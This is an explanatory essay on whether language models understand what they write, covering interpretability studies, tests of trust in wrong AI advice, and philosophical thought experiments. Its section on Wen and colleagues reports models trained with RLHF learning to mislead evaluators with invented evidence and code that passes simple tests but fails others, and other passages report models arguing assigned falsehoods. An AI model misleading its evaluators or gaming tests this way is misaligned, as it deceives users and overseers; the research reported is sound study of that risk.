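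About 73% of the remaining wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, for example by miscounting overlapping keys, and had little to do with writing. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might repeat the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after a crucial detail had been changed. In such cases the training text biases a model towards a plausible but wrong answer, though this has become rare in the best models.

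### What researchers can see inside

We can't always tell from a model's answers whether it worked something out or relied on a familiar phrase, so some researchers look at the network itself. If fluency and grasp depended on different parts of the network, that would help explain why one can fail while the other works.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for such a division in five models. They chose five tasks that test formal competence, such as subject-verb agreement, and five that test functional competence. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task.

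A model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". The researchers also run it on "The key on the cabinet", which takes "is", and record the activity inside the network. They then rerun the original phrase but replace the activity outside the suspected circuit with the recording from the singular phrase. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit alone is enough to handle the agreement.

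They first counted how many parts the circuits shared. Circuits for grammar shared few parts with circuits for reasoning or facts, but they also shared few with one another, so these models had no single region for language like the one in the human brain. They then tested whether the circuit for one task could also do another. Circuits did better on other tasks of the same type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type.

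This is some evidence that a model handles grammar and content partly by different means. It fits the examinations in which a model did well at one and badly at the other, but nobody has traced those failures to particular circuits. We also can't tell from this evidence whether a functional circuit contains anything like a model of its subject. A circuit that can name the right capital city on its own might store facts in an organised way or merely link one name to another.

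Other research on grammar goes a little further. Mahowald and colleagues describe studies that trained a simple program to read a word's part of speech from a model's internal activity, and others that changed this activity and observed the effect on the model's output. Changing it is the stronger test, because a network can contain information without using it. To study potemkins the same way, researchers could look for the circuit a model uses to explain ABAB and the one it uses to write a rhyme, and check whether they overlap. If they barely overlapped, that would help explain the failed rhyme.

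### Grasp varies by model and subject

A model can grasp some parts of a case but not others. Karp and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 101 past cases before it failed to apply the law in the Polish examination. It determined basic facts, such as whether the appellant had paid the fee or notified the other side, with about 98% accuracy. Its legal Polish was equally competent when it established these facts and when it failed to decide a case.

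Models with equally good language can also differ widely in knowledge. In the Igbo tests, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both wrote almost perfectly, but Gemini's score for cultural accuracy was more than eight times as high. Gemini was also the only model whose accuracy rose when the questions were in Igbo, from 0.24 in English to 0.78 when the instructions were in Igbo too. Testing it only in English would have underestimated its knowledge, perhaps because it had learned things from Igbo texts that it could not easily retrieve in English.

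The variation persists in the newest models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen gave 16 correct answers in a row 93% of the time on families of mathematical and symbolic questions, but only 48% of the time on families of questions about pictures.

Whether a language model grasps what it writes about therefore depends on the model and the subject. GPT-4.1 did not grasp the procurement law it wrote about, and most of the models in the Igbo study knew very little about the customs they described. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, however, required a grasp of number theory that few people have. A judge can't tell these cases apart by fluency and has to test the particular model on the particular subject.

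## Why do people believe fluent text that is wrong?

Few people test a model on a subject before they ask it a question. They usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they have to judge the reply largely by how it reads. People judged human speakers by how they sounded long before chatbots existed, and in 1970 a group of researchers set out to show how badly this could mislead listeners.

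### The Doctor Fox lecture

That year an actor lectured for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about, and then took questions for half an hour. His audience was some American university teachers on a course about teaching in the health professions. The organisers introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He "looked distinguished and sounded authoritative" (Armstrong, 1980).

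Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly devised the lecture and published their results in 1973. According to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a review of 40 years of research on the lecture, they took a popular article on game theory and filled it with ambiguities, invented terms, false inferences and contradictory statements. The actor added lively gestures, jokes and references to unrelated topics.

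The researchers later showed a film of the lecture to two more groups. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online forum discussion of the original paper, gives the three audience sizes as 11, 11 and 33. The audiences included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. All three groups rated the lecture favourably, and Armstrong reports that nobody realised it was nonsense. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly concluded that an impressive speaker had given experienced educators the illusion of having learned something.

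Their questionnaire could hardly support that conclusion. It asked, for example, whether Fox seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and put his material across in an interesting way. A listener who had understood nothing could honestly have said yes to all of these. Some written comments also hint that listeners had trouble with the talk. One person found it "too intellectual", and another felt that Fox had left out the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together. *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) reports a better experiment. In it Ware, one of the researchers behind the first study, concedes that they had neither tested the listeners nor asked them whether they had learned anything.

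### What a lively delivery hides

Ware and Williams filmed the same actor giving six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. In the fullest version he made 26 points. In the other two he made 14 and 4, and filled the rest of the time with irrelevant examples, short stories and talk about what he was going to cover. He delivered each version once with enthusiasm and humour and once flatly. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

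| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was flat, students rated the full lecture, which had 26 points, well above the one with 14, so they could notice that material was missing. When the delivery was lively, their ratings did not differ significantly, even between the lectures with 26 points and 4. Students who saw the lively lectures also did better on the test, so the liveliness did not only mislead them. They may have learned more or just tried harder with the questions, and Ware and Williams could not tell which.

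Students seem to ignore a lecture's delivery when they have a reason to. Strømsø describes a 1982 reanalysis of these and similar experiments. In some of them, students knew in advance that they would earn money for correct test answers. For those students, only the content of the lecture affected their ratings and scores.

In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed students the original film forty years later, gave them the original questionnaire, and got the same favourable ratings in every sample. When they also asked the students directly whether they had learned anything, most said no, and Peer and Babad concluded that the students had enjoyed the lecture without being deceived. Strømsø points out that about 30% did think they had learned something, which is a lot for a lecture with no content. He suspects this had less to do with Fox's charm than with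 students' general tendency to overestimate what they know. Students already familiar with game theory also found Fox entertaining, but said the content was meaningless.

The Doctor Fox lecture is therefore good evidence that people will praise an empty performance, but much weaker evidence that they will believe it. Fox also contradicted himself throughout, so there was little to believe. A chatbot's wrong answer is usually more dangerous because it contains a definite claim that a reader can act on.

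### Why fluency is usually good evidence

Fluency is a fairly reliable sign of knowledge in people, because fluent detail is hard to fake. Even Fox needed an invented biography and a script that others had written.

How much a listener should infer depends on how often ignorant speakers manage to sound fluent. By the ordinary rules of probability,

odds that the speaker knows, after a fluent answer = odds before × (share of knowledgeable speakers who are fluent ÷ share of ignorant speakers who are fluent)

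Suppose 60% of people who know a subject can give a fluent, detailed answer about it, and only 5% of people who don't know it can. A fluent answer then multiplies the odds that the speaker knows the subject by 12, so a listener who began by thinking both equally likely should now be about 92% sure that the speaker knows it. Suppose also that a model answers fluently 98% of the time when it knows the subject and 95% of the time when it doesn't. A fluent answer from the model hardly changes the odds, and the same listener should be only 51% sure that the model knows the subject.

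These numbers are invented, but they show how a sensible habit can mislead people when they apply it to a machine. The same habit helps explain the ELIZA effect.

### Ten experts check the answers

*Credible Without Credit* (Peskoff and Stewart, 2023) gives a rough measure of how fluent early chatbots' wrong answers were compared with their right ones. Ten experts, in fields from toxicology to ballroom dancing, each wrote five common and five specialised questions. They then rated the answers of ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for web search, on scales from 1 to 5.

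The answers averaged 4.5 for coherence and 4.2 for conciseness, but their accuracy varied much more. The experts put 111 of the 200 answers in the two most accurate categories and 38 in the two least accurate, and seven of the ten experts gave at least one answer the lowest possible score. When the toxicologist asked about one kind of acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, ChatGPT listed the causes of the other kind. YouChat confused the waltz with the Viennese waltz and described the wrong dance. ChatGPT also credited the American Thyroid Association with advice about thyroid nodules it does not give. A reader without training in medicine or dance would have found nothing odd about how these answers were written.

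Even the neuroscientist gave full marks for accuracy to an answer citing a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find. She knew enough to judge the science, but she could check the reference only by looking it up.

More coherent answers also tended to get higher marks for accuracy, so coherence was of some use as a clue. But the same expert gave both marks, and one who liked an answer's content may have marked its coherence more generously. The experts also set their own standards. ChatGPT answered no when asked whether the soprano Maria Callas was American, added that she was born in New York, and got 1 for accuracy. YouChat answered yes and got only 2. The ten experts were acquaintances of the researchers, and both chatbots are now very old.

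Peskoff and Stewart did not show the answers to lay readers, so their survey doesn't measure how many people would have believed the wrong ones. The experts were fairly forgiving. About 70% would recommend the chatbots for general questions about their field, slightly more than would recommend Wikipedia, but for professional use only three would recommend ChatGPT and none would recommend YouChat.

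### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people believe a model's wrong answers. The researchers used questions with known answers and controlled how often the model was right. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half right.

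Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "adviser", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, the model that had beaten real people in the imitation game, and it argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned to it. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation.

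The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | no | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure of, and had right | yes | 67% | 21% |
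| One the participant was sure of, and had right | no | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how many people it persuaded. In the last row, participants had been about 95% sure of the right answer before the assistant argued for a wrong one. An assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of them and one that had been right every time persuaded 38%, but this difference could easily be chance.

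With feedback, participants learned to tell a good assistant from a bad one, though not perfectly. On questions they were unsure about, 61% still sided with an assistant after watching it fail four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have changed their minds by chance. The remaining changes are harder to justify, because participants in this group rated the assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

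People relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and their trust fell only when they saw that it had made mistakes. People often don't get this feedback in real life. Someone who takes a model's advice about a diet or a career may wait years for the result, and even then may not know whether the advice was to blame.

### What an explanation adds

Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations from a model raised readers' confidence without any gain in accuracy. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues included a more extreme comparison, between participants who had a conversation with the assistant and participants who saw only a one-line message stating its answer. On the fifth question, where the assistant was always wrong, 42% of those who had a conversation gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the message. The wrong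 answer was the same in both cases, so the assistant's arguments had made it more believable.

Arguments also gave people something to check. In the earlier conversations without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line messages showed no such difference, persuading 25% when right and 32% when wrong. People who discussed a question could apparently spot some of the bad arguments. But they did not conclude that the assistant was unreliable, and they were just as open to its next argument. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to judge the assistant unreliable without outside confirmation.

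This protection depended on how confident people were in their first answer. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims had an advantage over false ones of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident, and about 1 point among people who were 50% confident. People who consult a chatbot are more likely to be in the second group. Confidence was also an unreliable guide to accuracy, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

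Participants who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced", however, so this result is consistent with the evidence that experts catch errors in their own fields. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. Participants were more likely to end up agreeing with the assistant if it flattered them in its first message, but the flattery wasn't assigned at random, so it may not have been the cause.

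### When the adviser is a person

In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant, who had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, including those in which the participant and adviser agreed from the start, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the figures were 83% and 50%.

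The model achieved this even though 94% of the people who talked to it said afterwards, correctly, that it was an AI. They also rated it more reliable and more likeable than other participants rated the human advisers. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages.

The human advisers' difficulties support the idea that people need knowledge to give a convincing explanation. They used mathematics in 13% of their conversations, compared with 59% for the model. Even when they were defending the correct answer, they made false statements 35% of the time, compared with 5% for the model. One of them explained that helium lets a balloon "defy gravity". In the final conversation, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when their assigned answer was true and 33% when it was false. GPT-5 did so 78% and 63% of the time, respectively.

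A listener who judged a human adviser by the quality of the argument would therefore have moved towards the truth quite often. This method seems to work less well with a model, which can argue competently for either side. However, the experiment was too small to confirm this, because the difference between the human and machine patterns was not statistically significant.

### Training a model to win approval

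GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 argued for wrong answers because the researchers told them to. A model could also become more convincing than it deserves without any such instruction, if the people who rate its answers during training approve of wrong ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT.)

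The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People recruited online, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program on their own test cases. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct verdicts.

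After the models' training, the evaluators approved of their answers more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points for the reading questions and 14 for the programs, but the answers were hardly more correct. The evaluators also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers. With one version of the training, that share rose from 41% to 65% for questions about the passages. For programs, it rose by 18 points.

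The models had learned to defend wrong answers with evidence selected from the passage or invented, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. Their programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people check for. Some programs passed every test an evaluator thought of but failed on other inputs.

The time limit probably exaggerated the effect on the reading questions. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, and almost nobody can read that much carefully in three minutes. The evaluators had to rely on the model's argument because they could not check most of it. The training on programs used no human ratings. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. This reward closely imitated how the evaluators judged, but it also encouraged the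 weakness that the experiment later found.

These models were small and are now several generations old, so the figures are of historical interest, but the experiment suggests that a model can become more persuasive without gaining knowledge.

### Does a misleading model know better?

Someone who persuades people of a falsehood may understand the subject well, like a barrister who wins a bad case. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can give true answers but gives deceptive ones when its instructions or rewards favour them. They distinguish this from incidental falsehoods, such as an invented reference, which a model may produce because its text is not tied closely enough to the facts.

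The assistants in the 2026 experiments could answer the questions correctly if asked to, as some of their behaviour shows. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it switched to the correct answer in 54% of conversations. Across all the experiments, the models abandoned a false position in 8% of conversations and a true one only once in 1,467. In a few cases the model even corrected a participant who already agreed with the false answer.

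These experiments therefore show how easily a fluent argument can persuade people who don't know the answer. They give no reason to think that the model did not understand physics or probability. A model that didn't understand these subjects but wrote equally well might persuade just as many people, but Jones and colleagues did not test one.

The ten-expert survey is better evidence about ignorance, since nobody had told ChatGPT to confuse two kinds of acidosis. The models that Wen and colleagues trained are harder to classify. Nobody told them to mislead, and their answers did not become more accurate, so they had not gained much understanding of the passages. Some of them might still have registered internally that an answer was wrong. The researchers tested for this with a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that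 other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models. They may have had no internal sign of the error, or the probe may have measured the wrong signal.

People being advised can rarely tell whether an assistant is wrong by mistake or because someone instructed it to be. After the first experiment, participants who had faced the assistant that was always wrong knew it had misled them, but they rated two explanations about equally likely: that it had made honest errors (an average of 5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9).

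One real mistake did turn up in the same experiments. While arguing the correct side of whether a shrunken Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball, GPT-5 repeatedly said that Mount Everest would be about 0.15 millimetres high on a ball 57 millimetres wide. The true figure is about 0.04 millimetres. Nobody had asked GPT-5 to lie, and it didn't need to lie to make its case. A participant who checked only the final answer would have found it correct and missed the error.

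## Would a perfect imitation require understanding?

Many of the judges described so far went wrong because they lacked knowledge, time or suspicion, and a better judge might have been right. Anyone with a calculator could have caught GPT-5's mistake about Mount Everest. Philosophers have argued about a harder case, in which no judge could ever tell a machine's answers from those of a person who understands. If such a machine could still lack understanding, no conversation could prove that a machine understands, and even Turing's oral examination would provide only evidence.

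### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers aren't told whether he ate the hamburger, but they answer that he didn't. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

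Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, and that the symbols he returns are answers, but he doesn't. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and does so just as well, because he understands them.

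His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could follow any such rules, and so give a native speaker's answers.
3. That person would still understand no Chinese.
4. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
5. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

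Searle's conclusion, which is narrower than people often suppose, is that nothing understands merely because it runs the right program. He still thought that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that Martians might understand with brains made of something else, and that people might one day build an artificial brain that understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that he also had a broader target, functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role.

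Searle used "understanding" to mean a state of mind that is about something. When he reads "hamburger", he knows that the word refers to hamburgers, whereas in Chinese he knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". This is closest to reference among the four senses of understanding given at the start. It can't be grasp, at least as a judge would test it, because Searle grants that the room gives perfect answers and still denies that it understands.

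Searle compared a program that simulates understanding to one that simulates a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet. His critics can answer that a simulated addition still gives a real sum. Much of the dispute depends on whether understanding is more like the rain or the sum. Searle would not accept the sum as a counterexample, because he held that a computer that prints "4" does not know that the symbol means four.

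### The system and the robot

Searle presented the argument to AI researchers and published their replies with his answers. According to the systems reply, which he heard at Berkeley, the man himself doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does. The system also includes the rule book and his scratch paper.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. This argument isn't decisive. If someone asks him in Chinese whether the man in the Chinese story ate his hamburger, he will give the right answer, but if they ask in English, he will say that he has no idea. A defender of the systems reply can take this as a sign that his head now contains two systems, and that the English-speaking one doesn't know what the other knows.

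Searle anticipated this version too. He replied that the two parts are nothing alike, since the English-speaking part knows that the story is about restaurants and the Chinese part only shuffles shapes. He also asked what reason there is, apart from its good answers, to think that the Chinese part understands, when he had devised the example to question whether good answers are enough. That challenge is fair, but Searle's confidence that nothing in the room understands comes mostly from asking the man, and the systems reply already grants that the man doesn't.

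In the robot reply, from Yale, the computer is inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for, such as hamburgers. Searle saw this as a concession that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he hands back move the robot's arms, but he knows none of this and understands no more than before.

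Searle's answer to the robot reply works only if the man's understanding is the one that matters. The connection between the camera and the hamburger belongs to the whole robot, so someone who rejects Searle's answer to the systems reply will reject this one too. The robot reply does add causal contact with things, which matters to people who think words refer to things through such contact. The original room had that contact only through the people who wrote its rules.

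Searle also conceded that a judge could reasonably be fooled by a perfect imitation. If a robot behaved like a person across a wide range of situations, he wrote, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we should stop crediting it with one once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did. We already know that a language model runs on a program, so on his view nothing it writes can show that it understands.

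### A machine with every conversation in storage

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a different machine to argue against the same position. He first revised the Turing test to remove the judges, because he thought it foolish to let the nature of intelligence depend on how gullible they are. In his version, a machine is intelligent (in the sense of having thought or reason at all) if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that no judge happens to make.

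He then described a machine with that capacity. A very large team of programmers lists every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's contributions make sense. To keep the answers consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine searches its list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is over.

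If the programmers have done their job, every reply makes sense. Yet the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", in Block's words, because all the intelligence it displays, including any clever pun, belongs to the programmers who thought of its replies.

Nobody could build it. Block cites an old estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

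(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations. A more economical machine would store them as a tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge could say at each point. Only the judge's half of the conversation then multiplies the entries. The table applies Block's assumptions to his hour and to a game of eight messages, the typical length in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests.

| Conversation | Entries in a full list | Replies in a tree |
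|---|---|---|
| 8 sentences, 4 by the judge | 10¹²⁰ | about 10⁶⁰ |
| 100 sentences, 50 by the judge | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | about 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even at one atom per reply, storing the tree for the eight-message game would take ten billion Earths. The true number of replies is higher, because a judge may also type gibberish and the machine must respond sensibly to that too.

A machine that only looks up its answers has an easier task if something limits what the judge can say. Suppose the rules of a contest leave the judge only 1,000 things to say at each turn. Four turns then require 1,000⁴ replies, or a trillion, which a few hard disks could store. Somebody would still have to write them all, but a fixed topic and a short game can greatly reduce the number needed.

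### Why an impossible machine might matter

Block knew that the machine was impossible in practice but thought that this made no difference, because he was testing a claim about what intelligence is. If someone defined life in a way that made paper clips alive, pointing this out would be enough to refute the definition, even without a better one. Similarly, if intelligence is defined as the capacity to respond sensibly, then whatever has that capacity must be intelligent in any situation we can coherently describe. Block's machine has the capacity but isn't intelligent, so the definition is wrong.

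He also concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. One of his examples is a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that in effect they play each other. Anyone who learns of the trick stops admiring his chess, even though his moves are just as good.

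Block thought a mind could work differently from a human one and still be intelligent. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds process information quite differently. He said that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His argument rules out only one very poor kind of processing. Unlike Searle, he thought that some systems in which people merely shuffle symbols would be intelligent, if the causal relations among the systems' states mirrored those among our mental states.

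*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence. The argument has some force, because a machine with only stored sentences can't discuss this morning's news. Block had to answer that objection himself. He said that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, and that such a man would still be intelligent. But if someone told Crusoe the news, he could draw conclusions from it that nobody had prepared. Block's machine could print the same conclusions only if its programmers had anticipated someone telling it the news.

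Grasp has to extend to new cases. Block's machine would pass any test of grasp that fits into an hour, but no case is new to it, because the programmers wrote an answer for each one. A judge who doesn't know how the machine works can't tell. The machine therefore shows that grasp depends not only on giving the right answers but also on where they came from. Researchers face a milder form of this problem when they ask a language model a question that may have been in its training data.

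A language model can't work by pure lookup, as Block's machine does, because even one with trillions of adjustable numbers is far too small to store 10⁶⁰ replies. It has to compute most of them, but it could still do this badly, by combining memorised passages with rules of thumb that fail in unexpected places.

### Dennett's defence of a hard test

Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whose work GPT-3 later imitated, defended Turing's test in "Can Machines Think?" (1985). He relied on what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could win an unrestricted imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things.

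He explained it with a test for great cities. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish for lunch. The test works because a city with all of these things will almost certainly have a great deal else, even though they don't define greatness. A small town could cheat by hiring a few dozen musicians, some basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, but only if it knew in advance what the visitor would look for.

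A judge in an unrestricted game can ask about anything. In one of Dennett's examples, the judge tells a joke about an Irishman who gets two wishes from a genie. He asks for a pint of Guinness, finds that the glass refills itself as he drinks, and uses his second wish to ask for another one. The judge asks the witness to explain the story and say whether there is anything funny or sad about it. To answer well, the witness must know that a glass that never empties makes a second one pointless, and must also know something about drinkers, wishes and jokes about the Irish. The judge can then change the drink or the number of wishes and ask again. Since nobody can prepare for all such questions, a machine that keeps answering them well must have some way of working out the answers.

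Dennett and Block can both be mostly right, because Block showed that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, while Dennett was arguing about which machines could exist. The size of the table, 10⁶⁰ replies, is a good reason to doubt that an actual machine uses a trick like Block's. Block reports that Dennett would also have amended the definition of intelligence to require that a machine avoid an explosive search through possibilities. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the amended definition refers to how the machine works inside.

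Dennett also made clear that the test is spoiled when judges ask only the expected questions. He tried CYRUS, a program that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state. It did well on Vance's travels and meetings, but when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it couldn't answer yes or no. A visitor who kept to the expected questions would have been impressed. Dennett made a similar complaint about the PARRY experiment.

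By this standard, the language models' victories in the imitation game are weak evidence, because the judges made small talk in most games. Rapaport uses Dennett's later distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing", and thinks that models pass only when the conversation is friendly. He lists 18 abilities that a demanding judge should look for, including asking real questions, remembering earlier conversations and caring about truth, and finds that current models lack many of them. Some of his verdicts already look doubtful. For example, he sees no evidence that models can make their own plans, but it is hard to see how Claude could have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without planning.

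The potemkin results raise a more serious difficulty for Dennett. His quick probe works on cities and people because certain qualities usually occur together in them. A model that can explain a rhyme scheme but not use it breaks this pattern, so a judge can infer less from each success. But Dennett's judge can also ask the model to use the scheme. The difficulty therefore counts more against short examinations than against his unrestricted one, although a judge would have to question a language model for longer.

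### Questions that only a human life could answer

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French accepted that a machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but argued that no machine could pass unless it had experienced the world as people do. He thought a clever judge could expose any other machine with what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime.

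One of his questions is how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a new breakfast cereal. Nobody has learned the answer, since the word is made up. But most English speakers will dislike it, perhaps because it sounds like "flub", "ugly" or "blob", which have unappetising associations. "Flugly" would be an unfortunate surname for a film star, but it might suit a child's teddy bear. Another method measures how quickly people recognise words. They recognise "butter" slightly faster if they have just seen "bread".

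The judge would prepare by asking a sample of people such questions. In the game, both witnesses would answer the same questions, and the judge would pick the one whose answers were closer to the sample's. *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) extends the argument from mental to physical differences. French thought indirect questions could even reveal that a witness had a different kind of body.

French thought the Turing test detects only human intelligence. He compared it to a test for flight on an island where seagulls are the only things that fly. The islanders decide that something flies if nobody watching on radar can tell it from a seagull. Helicopters and bats would fail this test, although they fly. French's argument is therefore about whether a machine shares human experience, and a machine could fail his questions and still grasp physics or law.

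In 2001 Peter Turney, a computer scientist, replied with a very simple program that counted how often words occurred near each other in 350 million web pages. He claimed that these counts were enough to give human-like answers to subcognitive questions. French and Christophe Labiouse answered in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program failed even on simple subcognitive questions, because it couldn't account for context or how the concepts in a question relate to each other. They added that a clever judge would expose the program even if it could answer many such questions.

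They were probably right about that program, but a language model differs in exactly these respects. Like the program, it learns from which words people use together, but it takes the whole question into account when it answers. People's associations show up throughout their writing, from brand names to insults, so a model may learn many of them without having the experiences that produced them.

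French's method might even favour the machine. Individual people have odd tastes, while a model that has learned from millions of writers could come closer to the average answer than any one person does. A judge who chose the witness nearest the average would then choose the machine, much as judges chose GPT-4.5 over real people. The judge could instead look for answers that are too typical, but a persona prompt could give the model a few odd tastes.

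None of the games described earlier tested this properly, since no judge brought survey results. So French's claim that a computer without human experience "will always be unmasked" is still open, at least for text. His timing questions are easier to answer. Programmers can add a delay of any length, so they could give each word a human delay if they knew how long it should be.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

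Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument about language models. In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), they imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and can message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

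The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it worked for B. The octopus doesn't know what a rope or a coconut is, but it has noticed that B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails. It sends that reply, and A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on how to defend herself. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, and that A would discover the deception if she survived, because a useful answer requires connecting words with actual sticks and bears.

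They support this with a definition. E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers want to get across. Meaning is a relation M between them:

M ⊆ E × I

The relation M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker could use it to convey. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. A system trained only on expressions gets only one side of each pair, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn M from any amount of text.

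If meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, it follows almost automatically that language alone can't supply it. The bear example is a separate matter, because it leads to a prediction about what the octopus will write. Bender and Koller considered the objection that enough text might let the octopus go on giving good answers without learning meaning. They replied that people always have new things to say about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. The same explosion makes Block's machine impossible, but it is a problem only for memorising, since a system that generalises from what it has read doesn't need a stored reply for each new message.

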